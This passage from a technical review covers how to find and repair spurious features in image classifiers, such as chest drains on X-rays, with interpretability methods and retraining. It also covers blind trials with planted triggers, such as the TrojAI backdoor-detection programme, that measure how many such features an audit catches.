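Fel and colleagues give indirect evidence that the choices were good, though they don't report the accuracy of the individual judgements. They used the selected features to find X-rays that probably did and didn't show a drain, then used those X-rays to estimate an eight-dimensional space of activity related to drains. They also calculated a drain direction from actual drain labels, and about 96% of its squared length lay inside that space. A random eight-dimensional space would contain about 1%. Retraining the classifier to avoid using this space raised its worst-group accuracy to the level of balanced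 training, and in some versions above it.

The search had more help than an ordinary audit would. The general instructions listed medical devices and printed text as examples of spurious cues, so the model didn't have to generate those examples itself. To estimate the space, the researchers also used 600 X-rays balanced by collapse and drain status. A hospital couldn't build such a set from its own X-rays if every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, and other hospitals would need drain labels to build one. With the general instructions, the model missed 6 of the 24 features it identified with the tube instructions, although some of those 6 may not have represented tubes.

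A judge can easily recognise a drain. A feature for a scanner's field strength, as in SpurBreast, might be active all over five normal-looking scans, and a judge would probably call it anatomy or find no pattern. Here too, the auditor should check unexplained features against the stored scanner data.

Even a recognisable feature can be misleading. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2 that responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Anyone judging a feature should therefore see images from more than one collection, including some that activate it only moderately. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a feature in an object detector that responds strongly to hands, and suggests that the detector may use hands as a shortcut. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the images show only that the detector represents hands, not that it relies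 on them to detect objects.

The 24 tube features are also an example of splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several entries, for example by the drain's position or angle. Switching off one entry may change little because the others still indicate a drain, so the auditor should group related entries and switch them off together.

### Following links between features

A dictionary for one layer can show that a network represents graffiti, but not how graffiti contributes to "freight car". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds those links by training a dictionary for every layer. The importance of a link from feature u to a later feature d is

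I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′)

where m is the score for the class minus the average score over all classes, and u′ is the median activity of u across the dataset. If u is 4 units above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the score by 0.2, the link is worth 0.4. The method starts with the three most important features in the last layer, finds the three in the layer before that affect them most, and continues back to the first layer. The auditor then has only three features per layer to interpret.

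The researchers tried this on one image from each of seven ImageNet classes whose spurious features Neuhaus and colleagues had already found, and they found the spurious feature each time. For "freight car", for example, the final feature drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. But the researchers knew what to look for and chose images that contained it, so the result doesn't show how often the method would detect unknown spurious features.

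They then switched off the spurious feature in each class. The mean AUC for telling real class images from images with only the spurious feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, which uses all of a class's training images, raised the AUC to 0.917. Switching off one feature identified from one image therefore achieved about 80% of the improvement from that correction, which is strong evidence that the model relied on the feature. About two thirds of the gap to a perfect AUC remained, so the model was still using the spurious feature in other ways or making errors for other reasons.

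People in the study also rated features without knowing whether they came from a dictionary or were single neurons. They found the dictionary features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer, but dictionary features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in other layers. Some responded to things like the narrow space between two objects, which an auditor could easily overlook.

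### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder learns the links directly. Each layer of a vision transformer has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a step called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. The transcoder predicts the output of the MLPs:

zˡ = φ(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{m=1}^{l} W_dec^{m→l} zᵐ

Here xˡ is the input to the MLP at layer l, zˡ holds the features at that layer, φ keeps only a few of them active, and ŷˡ is the predicted output. Features from layer 3 can therefore contribute directly to the prediction at layer 8. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one layer, while a transcoder approximates the calculation that connects the layers.

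Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used the transcoder's weights to map which concepts feed into which. The raw weight between a feature s and a later feature t is

w(s→t) = (Σ_l W_dec^{s,l}) · W_enc^t

The sum is what s writes to the layers between the two features, and the dot product measures how strongly t responds to it. Two features can have a large weight but rarely occur together, so Chen and colleagues multiplied w by the share of cases in which both were active. They tested the result on 50 ImageNet classes by removing the ten concepts most strongly linked to each class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they chose the concepts by w alone, and it didn't fall when they chose them at random.

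Their September study also proposes a way to discover spurious features automatically. For a given class, a program finds the concept that most influences the class score, then looks for features that are strongly linked to that concept but rarely active alongside it in images of the class. The study illustrates this with two classes and doesn't measure a detection rate. The program found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported.

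The rule would fail on the archive of 1,000 X-rays. Drains appear in 98% of its images of collapsed lungs, and the method treats a feature with strong links and frequent co-occurrence as a legitimate cause. It could flag the drain only if the auditor ran it on images of collapsed lungs from a place where drains were uncommon. Those images would not need drain labels, but someone would have to choose their source without knowing that drains had to be uncommon there.

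Chen and colleagues also switched off background features in a classifier trained on the pictures of water birds and land birds. They removed features important on only one of the two backgrounds and kept those important on both. Accuracy on water birds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% and 56% when they used two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on water birds on land to 22%. Switching off any group of features can change many outputs, so an auditor needs random removals as a control.

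A transcoder covers only the MLPs directly, so it gives an incomplete picture of shortcuts that depend on attention.

### An attention head drawn to text

The attention step has several heads, each of which computes how much information to take from every patch. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched all 144 heads of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer trained on everyday photographs, for ones that concentrated on very few patches. On one chest X-ray, a head in layer 8 gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch of text in the corner. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%.

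The researchers then ran 200 X-rays of COVID-19 patients through the network. In 123 of them (62%), the head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the other 77. This is good evidence that the text drew the head's attention.

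To test whether the head affected diagnoses, the researchers removed it from a classifier already fine-tuned on chest X-rays, both alone and together with two other heads that focused on few patches.

| Heads removed | Diagnoses changed, head drawn to corner | Diagnoses changed, other images |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% |

Removing the heads changed some diagnoses, but no more often in the images where the text had attracted attention (p = 0.340 for one head and 0.532 for three). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores information about the text in many places, so other parts make up for the missing heads. Alternatively, the classifier may not rely on the text.

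Information can survive this kind of removal. Fel and colleagues trained a bird classifier while erasing all the background information that a linear classifier could use at its ninth layer. A more flexible classifier could still identify the background at that layer with an AUC above 0.98, and a linear one could identify it again two layers later. So finding no effect from removing three heads doesn't rule out that the network relies on the feature.

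But it doesn't show that the network relies on the text either. The researchers found the head in a network that had never learned to diagnose disease, and high-contrast text could attract its attention without affecting a diagnosis. They chose the other two heads for their concentrated attention, which doesn't establish that those heads carried information about text. When they themselves fine-tuned the original network on X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images, but this also measures attention, not its effect on the output. The sample was also small, so with three heads removed, diagnoses could change up to about 7 percentage points more often in the affected images without the test detecting it.

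An auditor should treat the text as a suspected shortcut until someone tests directly whether it affects the diagnoses. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that inspecting the network's mechanisms reveals what behavioural testing cannot, but removing heads is not the same as changing the text. They had already made X-rays with the text painted over, which they used to measure attention. An auditor could run the fine-tuned classifier on three versions of each of the 123 affected X-rays: the original, one with the text painted over, and one with an equal area painted over elsewhere. This would take 369 runs. If painting over the text changed more diagnoses than the control did, the classifier would be relying on the text, whichever heads carried the information. If painting over the text changed none of the 123 diagnoses, the rule of three would put the rate of such changes below about 2.4% for X-rays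 like these.

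## Retraining the model and checking that the reliance is gone

If an editing test confirms that a classifier relies on chest drains, its developers can retrain it to remove that reliance. Retraining also tests the audit. If the classifier missed collapsed lungs without drains because it relied on drains, it should miss far fewer of them once that reliance is gone. If it still misses them, the cause may be another spurious feature, or the collapses may be too small to see, and the auditor has to return to the list of suspected features.

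### Four ways to retrain

Standard training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all training images. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss on the training images in group g. In the archive of 1,000 X-rays, the drain-only classifier is wrong on 2% of all images but on 100% of its worst group. The lung-based classifier is wrong on 5% of every group. If the loss is the error rate, the drain-only classifier does better on the standard training objective, and the lung-based classifier does better on the Group DRO objective.

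A network that memorises its training images has almost no loss in any group, which leaves Group DRO nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. Worst-group accuracy for recognising blond hair was 41.1% with both standard training and Group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevents memorisation, raised it to 86.7% with Group DRO but lowered it to 37.8% with standard training. They also proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, because networks tend to do worse on new images from small groups. With 10 undrained and 490 drained collapses, this term is seven times larger for the undrained group.

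Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) freezes the other layers and retrains the last one on a small set of images in which the spurious correlation does not hold. This takes minutes on a single GPU, but it works only if the frozen layers still represent the core feature. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, and improves worst-group accuracy by using features from every layer.

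*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how much the starting network matters when retraining on images with edited spurious features. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network. A network trained only on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted features had not learned to represent the animals well enough, and it reached 19.0% when only the last layer was retrained and 71.3% when the whole network was.

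Projection removes the spurious feature from the network's internal activity. Let a be the activity at one layer, v a direction of length 1 that stands for "more drain", and z the average activity for images without a drain. An extra layer replaces a with

a′ = a − ((a − z) · v) v

If an X-ray's activity measures 5 along the drain direction v and undrained images average 1, the projection changes the 5 to 1. A simple way to find v is to take the average activity for collapsed lungs with a drain and subtract the average for those without one. As with a concept activation vector, both sets must have the same diagnosis. Even then, the projection can erase some information about the lung if the network represents lungs and drains in overlapping directions. A related method penalises sensitivity to v during retraining instead of changing the activity directly.

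*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds new training images. The method searches for a small edit to each training image that flips the classifier's output, and an expert judges whether the edit changed the core feature. Suppose an edit erases a chest drain and the classifier switches to "no collapse". The radiologist sees that the lung is still collapsed, so the developers add the edited image to the training data as an example of a collapsed lung without a drain. After retraining, they generate new edits and use the share that change the core feature, called the feedback accuracy, to help choose which version of the model to keep.

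| Method | What it changes | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | all the weights | the group of every training and validation image |
| Last-layer retraining | the last layer | the groups of a small balanced set |
| Projection | activity at one layer | drain or no drain, for a sample with the same diagnosis |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | the training data | no group labels, but an expert's verdict on each edit |

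### Getting group labels from heatmaps

Most archives have no drain labels. Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to infer them from the model's behaviour. If some heatmaps highlight the drain and others the lung, sorting the heatmaps should also sort the images. Delzer and Bender describe these steps:

1. Make a heatmap h_i for every image.
2. Score the similarity of each pair as s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and keep only the links between near neighbours.
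3. Put the scores in a matrix S and the total for each image on the diagonal of a matrix D. Compute the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues. They give each image a short list of coordinates.
4. Group the images by these coordinates, look at each cluster, and decide which feature it represents.

If the heatmaps formed two sets with no links between them, all the images in a set would get the same coordinates and the sets would be easy to separate, but real heatmaps rarely divide this cleanly. The method also depends on heatmaps differing when the model uses different features, but saliency maps often highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the model relies on it.

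### Nine repairs with very few conflict images

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these methods under conditions closer to those of a small medical project. They used five tasks:

- **Squares:** judge the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the spurious feature.
- **Smiling:** recognise a smile, with the boldness of a watermark as the spurious feature.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair, with the person's sex as the spurious feature.
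- **Camelyon17:** find breast cancer metastases in tissue, with a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** distinguish early from growing ovarian follicles by their cell layers, with size as the spurious feature.

The first four tasks came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, it was evenly split in one class and had the rarer value in 2% of the other. Each rare group therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

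The researchers trained one network per version and applied every method to that network. This table gives worst-group accuracy on test images when the methods had correct group labels.

| Dataset version | Before | Counterfactual distillation | Sensitivity penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
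| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
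| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Average | 22% | 63% | 61% | 48% | 48% | 36% |

Before repair, the network trained on the symmetric version of Camelyon17 scored 99% on its validation images but only 9.2% on its worst group. The best repair raised worst-group accuracy to 68.7%, which still left almost a third of that group misclassified. On the asymmetric version, counterfactual distillation lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging edited tissue requires a pathologist's expertise.

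Counterfactual distillation has the highest average, but unlike the other methods, it used feedback from a stand-in for a human expert, a network trained on balanced data. A team with such data could simply train on it. A human expert would need about 11 hours to judge four edits for each of 1,000 images, at ten seconds per edit. Delzer and Bender also helped develop the method, so this is not an independent test of it.

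Last-layer retraining, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because it usually had just 32 images, all from the original training set, and in most cases the network already classified them all correctly. The last layer therefore had almost no errors to learn from. Kirichenko recommends using images that the network has not seen. Under better conditions, in Alavi's experiments with water birds and land birds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 92.2%, while Group DRO reached 86.3%.

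Heatmap clustering gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions: both versions of Squares, symmetric Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17 and Follicles. The labels for Squares were nearly perfect. For symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images clustered as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged in that group. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand, with the advantage of knowing which feature they were looking for.

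For Blond, the clusters followed the colour of the background instead of the person's sex. For symmetric Camelyon17, they picked out images with a black bar, which appeared only in images of healthy tissue. Those clusters were useless as labels for the intended feature, but an auditor should add background colour and the black bar to the list of suspected spurious features.

Bad labels can make a repair harmful. On asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO reached 75.6% with correct labels but only 38.6% with labels from heatmaps, which is below the 42.1% measured before the repair. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO scored higher with the flawed labels (40.8%) than with the correct ones (4.8%). This is probably due to chance in choosing which version of the model to keep, since wrong labels are unlikely to be better in themselves.

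### Why two validation images cannot choose a model

Repair methods have settings, such as the layer where a projection is applied or the strength of a penalty. Developers try many combinations and keep the version that does best on validation images. Delzer and Bender chose the version with the highest average accuracy across the four groups. When a rare group has only two images, each one can change this average by 12.5 percentage points, about 49 times as much as an image from a group of 98.

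A version of the model that gets 40% of a rare group right has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right. If a team tries 20 such versions and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will score 100% on the rare group. The real figure is lower because versions of one network make similar mistakes, but each extra setting the team tries is another chance for a poor version to pass by luck. A version that gets 90% of the group right has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two images, so the team may discard it.

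In the study, validation scores sometimes led to bad choices. For asymmetric Blond, a projection after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but one after the sixth scored best on the test images. For Follicles with heatmap labels, using validation scores to choose a version of the sensitivity penalty was no better than picking at random, and the chosen version had a worst-group accuracy of 45.8%, below the original model's 48.1%. Group DRO's results were steadier, probably because it has fewer settings.

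### When repeating the rare images is enough

The results are more encouraging when there are many conflict images. In February 2026, Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that separate disease information from spurious information inside the network. They split the network's final activity into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the spurious feature, and minimised

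L = L_cls + λ D(z₁, z₂)

L_cls is the average loss for predicting the disease from z₁ and the spurious feature from z₂. D measures how much z₁ and z₂ depend on each other, and λ sets the weight given to D. The researchers tried several measures of dependence, as well as an adversarial method in which a second classifier learns to predict the spurious feature while the network learns to prevent this. The simplest alternative, rebalancing, repeats images from rare groups during training.

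One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays from CheXpert. The patient's sex agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, and the reversed test set had the opposite correlation. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the disease part of the activity, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Method | AUC, no correlation | AUC, reversed correlation | Sex predicted |
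|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing performed as well as the best methods, within the margin of error, and reached its best version in two minutes, compared with 52 minutes for mutual information. Distance correlation achieved little by itself. One likely reason is that z₁ and z₂ can't both be accurate and independent of each other when sex and disease are correlated in the training data.

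On retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, the more complex methods did help. The AUC on the reversed test set was 0.74 with standard training, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with both rebalancing and distance correlation.

The patient's sex remained partly predictable after rebalancing, but the AUC hardly changed when the correlation reversed. This is another case of a network representing a feature without relying on it much. An auditor shouldn't reject a repair just because a classifier can still detect the drain in the network's representation.

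Rebalancing requires knowing which group each training image belongs to and having enough different images in the groups being repeated. Müller and Berens drew their training set from about 100,000 X-rays. With only eight X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain, repeating each one a hundred times would mostly teach a network to recognise those eight images.

### Removing one spurious feature can expose another

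In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) pasted cars onto backgrounds next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model had to classify each car as urban or country. The background and the object each matched the label in 95% of the training images. This table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the background, the object or both did not match the label, compared with accuracy on images in the training proportions.

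| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The repair that used only background labels worked for the background, but it more than doubled the accuracy lost when the object was misleading. An audit that had identified only the background as a spurious feature would have reported a success. Last-layer retraining had the same side effect, but it was smaller.

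Li and colleagues conclude that removing one shortcut increases reliance on others. Alavi proves, for a simplified linear model, that removing a shortcut can cause new errors even if reliance on the remaining one stays the same. For example, a classifier might add up points for "collapse", with 3 points for the collapsed lung, 2 for a text marker from the portable machine, and −4 for the absence of a drain. An undrained collapse with the marker scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the classifier detects it. If the developers remove the reliance on the marker, the missing drain still subtracts 4 points, but the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the classifier misses the same patient.

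In this model the worst group never gets worse. If the marker's absence subtracts 2 points, an undrained collapse without a marker scores −3 before the repair and −1 after it. Once the developers also remove the reliance on drains, both patients score 3. Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs that had a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both. Removing reliance on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing reliance on both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a harder test with eight planted features, removing reliance on four of them cut accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

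Methods that guess the groups from a network's early mistakes don't avoid the problem. They usually rely on shortcuts being easier to learn than relevant features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises researchers for rarely stating this assumption. In the car experiment, the network learned the background in its first pass through the training data and the object mainly in its second. When one such method used mistakes from the first pass, it reduced the effect of a misleading background but increased the effect of a misleading object. With mistakes from the second pass, it did the reverse.

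### Which images to use for the retest

Images that the developers used to retrain the model or choose between versions can't give a fair estimate of the repaired model's accuracy. Before the repair begins, the team should set aside some images of undrained collapses and of drained lungs without a collapse, and use them only to test the final version. If the model fails and the team retrains it, the next final test needs new images. A model that misses 1% of undrained collapses has a 5% chance of detecting all 300 in a test set, and a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three tests on different sets.

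The auditor should also repeat the group tables for every other suspected feature, including those that caused no problem before the repair. These tables can reuse images from the audit if nobody used them to train the model or choose between versions. Plausible pairs of features need their own tables, because the largest losses in the car experiment occurred when both features misled the model.

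Editing tests on the repaired model should use different drains and, if possible, different editing software, because a model retrained on edited images may have learned to recognise the traces left by one program. Recording score changes as well as flips matters most when a model has several spurious features. In Alavi's test with eight planted features, changing one feature rarely flipped an output, because the other seven still favoured it. Counting flips revealed nothing in three of five runs, while measuring score changes revealed all eight features.

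Edits used for retraining need checking too. If an edit accidentally changes the core feature but the image keeps its old label, the model learns a wrong association. When Alavi removed only the background and let 5% of the edits contain such errors, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Finding no errors in 50 checked edits puts the error rate below about 6%, so it would not rule out a 5% error rate.

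Average accuracy may fall even if the repair works. In the car experiment, Group DRO with both kinds of label lowered it from 97.6% to 91.6% on images mixed in the same proportions as the training data, because the model had lost two cues that were usually right. A team that chose the final model by average accuracy would therefore return to the faulty one.

### When to collect new images instead

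Collecting conflict images is the better choice when the archive has almost none. Group DRO and last-layer retraining can't run if a group is empty. Projection can still run if one diagnosis includes images with and without the feature, and counterfactual distillation can create the missing images, but neither method provides the images from real patients needed for the retest. A developer who has to find 300 undrained collapsed lungs for testing could look for 600 and train on the other 300.

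New images are also the better choice if the network has never learned the core feature, if nobody can label or edit the spurious feature reliably, or if repairing one feature keeps exposing others. Müller and Berens cite earlier work on COVID-19 X-rays in which a smaller but carefully selected dataset gave better results on outside images.

Another 10,000 X-rays in the archive's proportions would help much less, because they would include only about 100 undrained collapses, and drains would predict the diagnosis as well as before. The team also needs both kinds of conflict image. If it added only 480 undrained collapses to the archive, the drain alone would still predict the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.74. Also adding 480 X-rays of patients whose lung has expanded again but who still have the drain would lower the AUC to 0.5.

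## What share of spurious features an audit catches

After a repair, an auditor can retest the model for every suspected feature, but not for features that nobody found. To judge whether the search was good enough, a reviewer needs its detection rate, the share of the model's spurious features that the audit finds. Nobody can calculate this rate for an ordinary model, because nobody knows how many spurious features it relies on. Researchers therefore deliberately add spurious features to the training data and count how many an audit finds.

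### How to run a blind trial

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the US government's TrojAI programme, which is a good example to copy. The programme tested software that looks for backdoors, hidden faults that make a network give a wrong output when a certain trigger appears, such as a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. A test team trained 19,264 networks and put backdoors in about half of them. Other teams wrote the detection programs, practised on one set of networks, and then submitted the programs to the test team, which ran them on networks the developers had never seen. The test team also kept a further holdout set to check whether developers had tuned their programs to the test set through repeated submissions.

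A trial of audits for spurious features could work like this:

1. A team that takes no part in the audit trains 40 networks and plants a feature in 20 of them. The features should include visible objects, text, blur, scanner settings and things that matter only when they are absent. They should also vary in how strongly they predict the label.
2. The same team confirms with edited images that each network relies on its planted feature. This check is necessary because networks often ignore such features. In SpurBreast, for example, they came to rely completely on only two of five.
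3. The auditors receive what they would have in a real audit: the network, ordinary images and the data stored with them. They don't know how many networks are clean. They have a fixed time to name any spurious features in each network.
4. Judges who don't know which auditor wrote which description compare the descriptions with the answer key.

The test needs clean networks as well as faulty ones, because otherwise an auditor could score well by naming a dozen suspected features every time. Suppose the auditors name the planted feature in 15 of the 20 faulty networks and report a spurious feature in 3 of the 20 clean ones. The detection rate is then 75% (95% Wilson interval 53–89%), and the false-alarm rate is 15% (5–36%).

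Calling a network "clean" only means that nobody planted anything in it. In nine of the first 12 TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean networks. Reese and colleagues suspect, but have not established, that some of these networks had learned shortcuts on their own. Before counting a false alarm, the judges should therefore use edited images and a control edit to test whether the network relies on the named feature. If it does, the auditor has made a real discovery, which the judges should report separately from the detection rate because they don't know how many other natural features the auditor missed.

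TrojAI eventually scored programs by AUC, using the probability each program assigned to a network having a backdoor. An earlier measure penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting these probabilities. AUC isn't enough for an audit, because developers can't repair or retest a feature that the auditor hasn't named. A detection rate from one trial may also not apply elsewhere, since some programs that did well on one round's image classifiers did poorly on those from other rounds.

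### Searching for triggers in an ImageNet network

The best-known trial with people is by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Kind of trigger | Examples | How often it produced the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | smiley, green star | 92–98% |
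| Style applied to the whole image | wood grain, jellybeans | 82–100% |
| Natural object in the image | fork, doughnut | 31–43% |

To plant the fork trigger, for example, they relabelled some photographs containing forks as "cicada". Each trigger affected only about one in 1,500 to 3,000 training images.

The researchers then used nine methods to produce pictures that push the network towards each planted label. They recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw those from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

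With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. Some of these answers were lucky guesses. If a share k of the answers came from recognising the trigger and the rest were random guesses, then

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, so k ≈ 0.42.

A real auditor would probably do worse, because nobody supplies eight options that include the right one.

No method helped people identify the four style triggers. If people only guessed on those, they must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight, or 63% after the same correction. The 42% average therefore combines a fair detection rate for visible objects with a near-zero rate for changes to the whole image.

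Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most of the methods had trouble highlighting the patch better than a simple edge detector did. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures the change in the output, consistently did better.

The same network contained four more triggers, all natural objects, which the researchers kept secret for a later contest. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the five entries.

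| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | found | missed | missed | missed |
| Prototype Generation | found | found | found | missed |
| TextCAVs | found | found | found | found |
| FEUD | found | missed | found | found |
| RFLA-Gen2 | found | found | found | found |

The entries got 15 of 20 guesses right, or 75%, but the test covered only four triggers, and the entrants knew there were exactly four. The two entries that found all of them also compared the network with a clean one, which makes the changes caused by planting easier to see. A hospital has no copy of its X-ray model without the spurious features, so it could not make this comparison. One entry also beat the 49% record on the original 12 triggers, but style triggers remained hard to find.

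### An automated auditor and models with two features

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used a language model to search for spurious features. It suggests a feature, generates or edits pictures to test it, runs the vision model on them, and revises the suggestion if the results don't fit. The researchers built 130 test models with 18 kinds of reliance on visual attributes. Each model combined an object detector with a second network that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing, such as when a bird was not on a beach.

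The agent's score depended on how well its descriptions predicted the model's responses to new pictures. Scores were lower when the model's reliance on a feature was weaker, and also when it was unexpected, as with a model that recognised aprons better on men. The score isn't a detection rate, because a partly correct description can still predict many responses.

The study does give detection rates for ten further models that each relied on two attributes. Five responded fully only when both attributes were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent identified both in four of these models. The other five responded fully when either attribute was present, and the agent identified both in only one of them. Li and colleagues think the agent stopped looking once it had found one explanation that worked.

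Five models are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the problem matters for X-rays. If either a chest drain or a text marker is enough for a model to diagnose a collapsed lung, an auditor who confirms the drain may not look any further. A trial with one planted feature per model can't show whether auditors stop after finding the first, so some models should contain several.

The agent also reported that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crossings to recognise pedestrians. This is a plausible finding about a driving model, but it can't count towards a detection rate because there is no answer key to check it against.

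### Trials with sound and sensor data

Trials outside vision give similar rates, and their results depend heavily on the planted feature. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (September 2026) trained five sound classifiers on clips in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. Four did significantly worse when the extra sound was missing, which is good evidence that they relied on it. The fifth, for dogs with a ticking clock, did not, so it served as a control.

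For each classifier, a program cut out the moments that most affected its output. Six audio-language models described these moments, and another language model looked for recurring themes in the descriptions. The method clearly named laughter, male speech and speaking, which were three of the four shortcuts, but described the fourth, wind behind birdsong, only as "Continuous Sound". Counting this as three hits out of four gives an interval of 30–95% for the share of shortcuts caught.

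If only the planted sounds count, the method reported no false shortcuts for the control or for the five classifiers trained on clean data. But for the clean applause classifier it listed "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attributed "Explosion" to a misheard burst of applause and the other two to sounds that were in the clips. An auditor who didn't know which sounds had been planted would have had to investigate all three.

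Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, planted a spike at the first point of every training example in one class. The data included heart recordings and readings from a walking robot. In 24 of 40 datasets the spike clearly harmed the network's performance on normal test data, so they used these 24 for the trial. Their score for a class is

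score = (largest average gradient at any time point) / (sum of the average gradients at all time points)

A high score means a single moment dominates. With a threshold of 0.15, the method caught the spike in 19 of the 24 datasets (79%, interval 60–91%) and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean versions.

The spike was unusually easy to detect because it was always in the same place, and the score is designed to find exactly this pattern. A shortcut spread over many time points would produce a much lower score. The threshold is also just above 0.146, the highest score for clean data. If the researchers chose the threshold after seeing these scores, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that new data would produce few.

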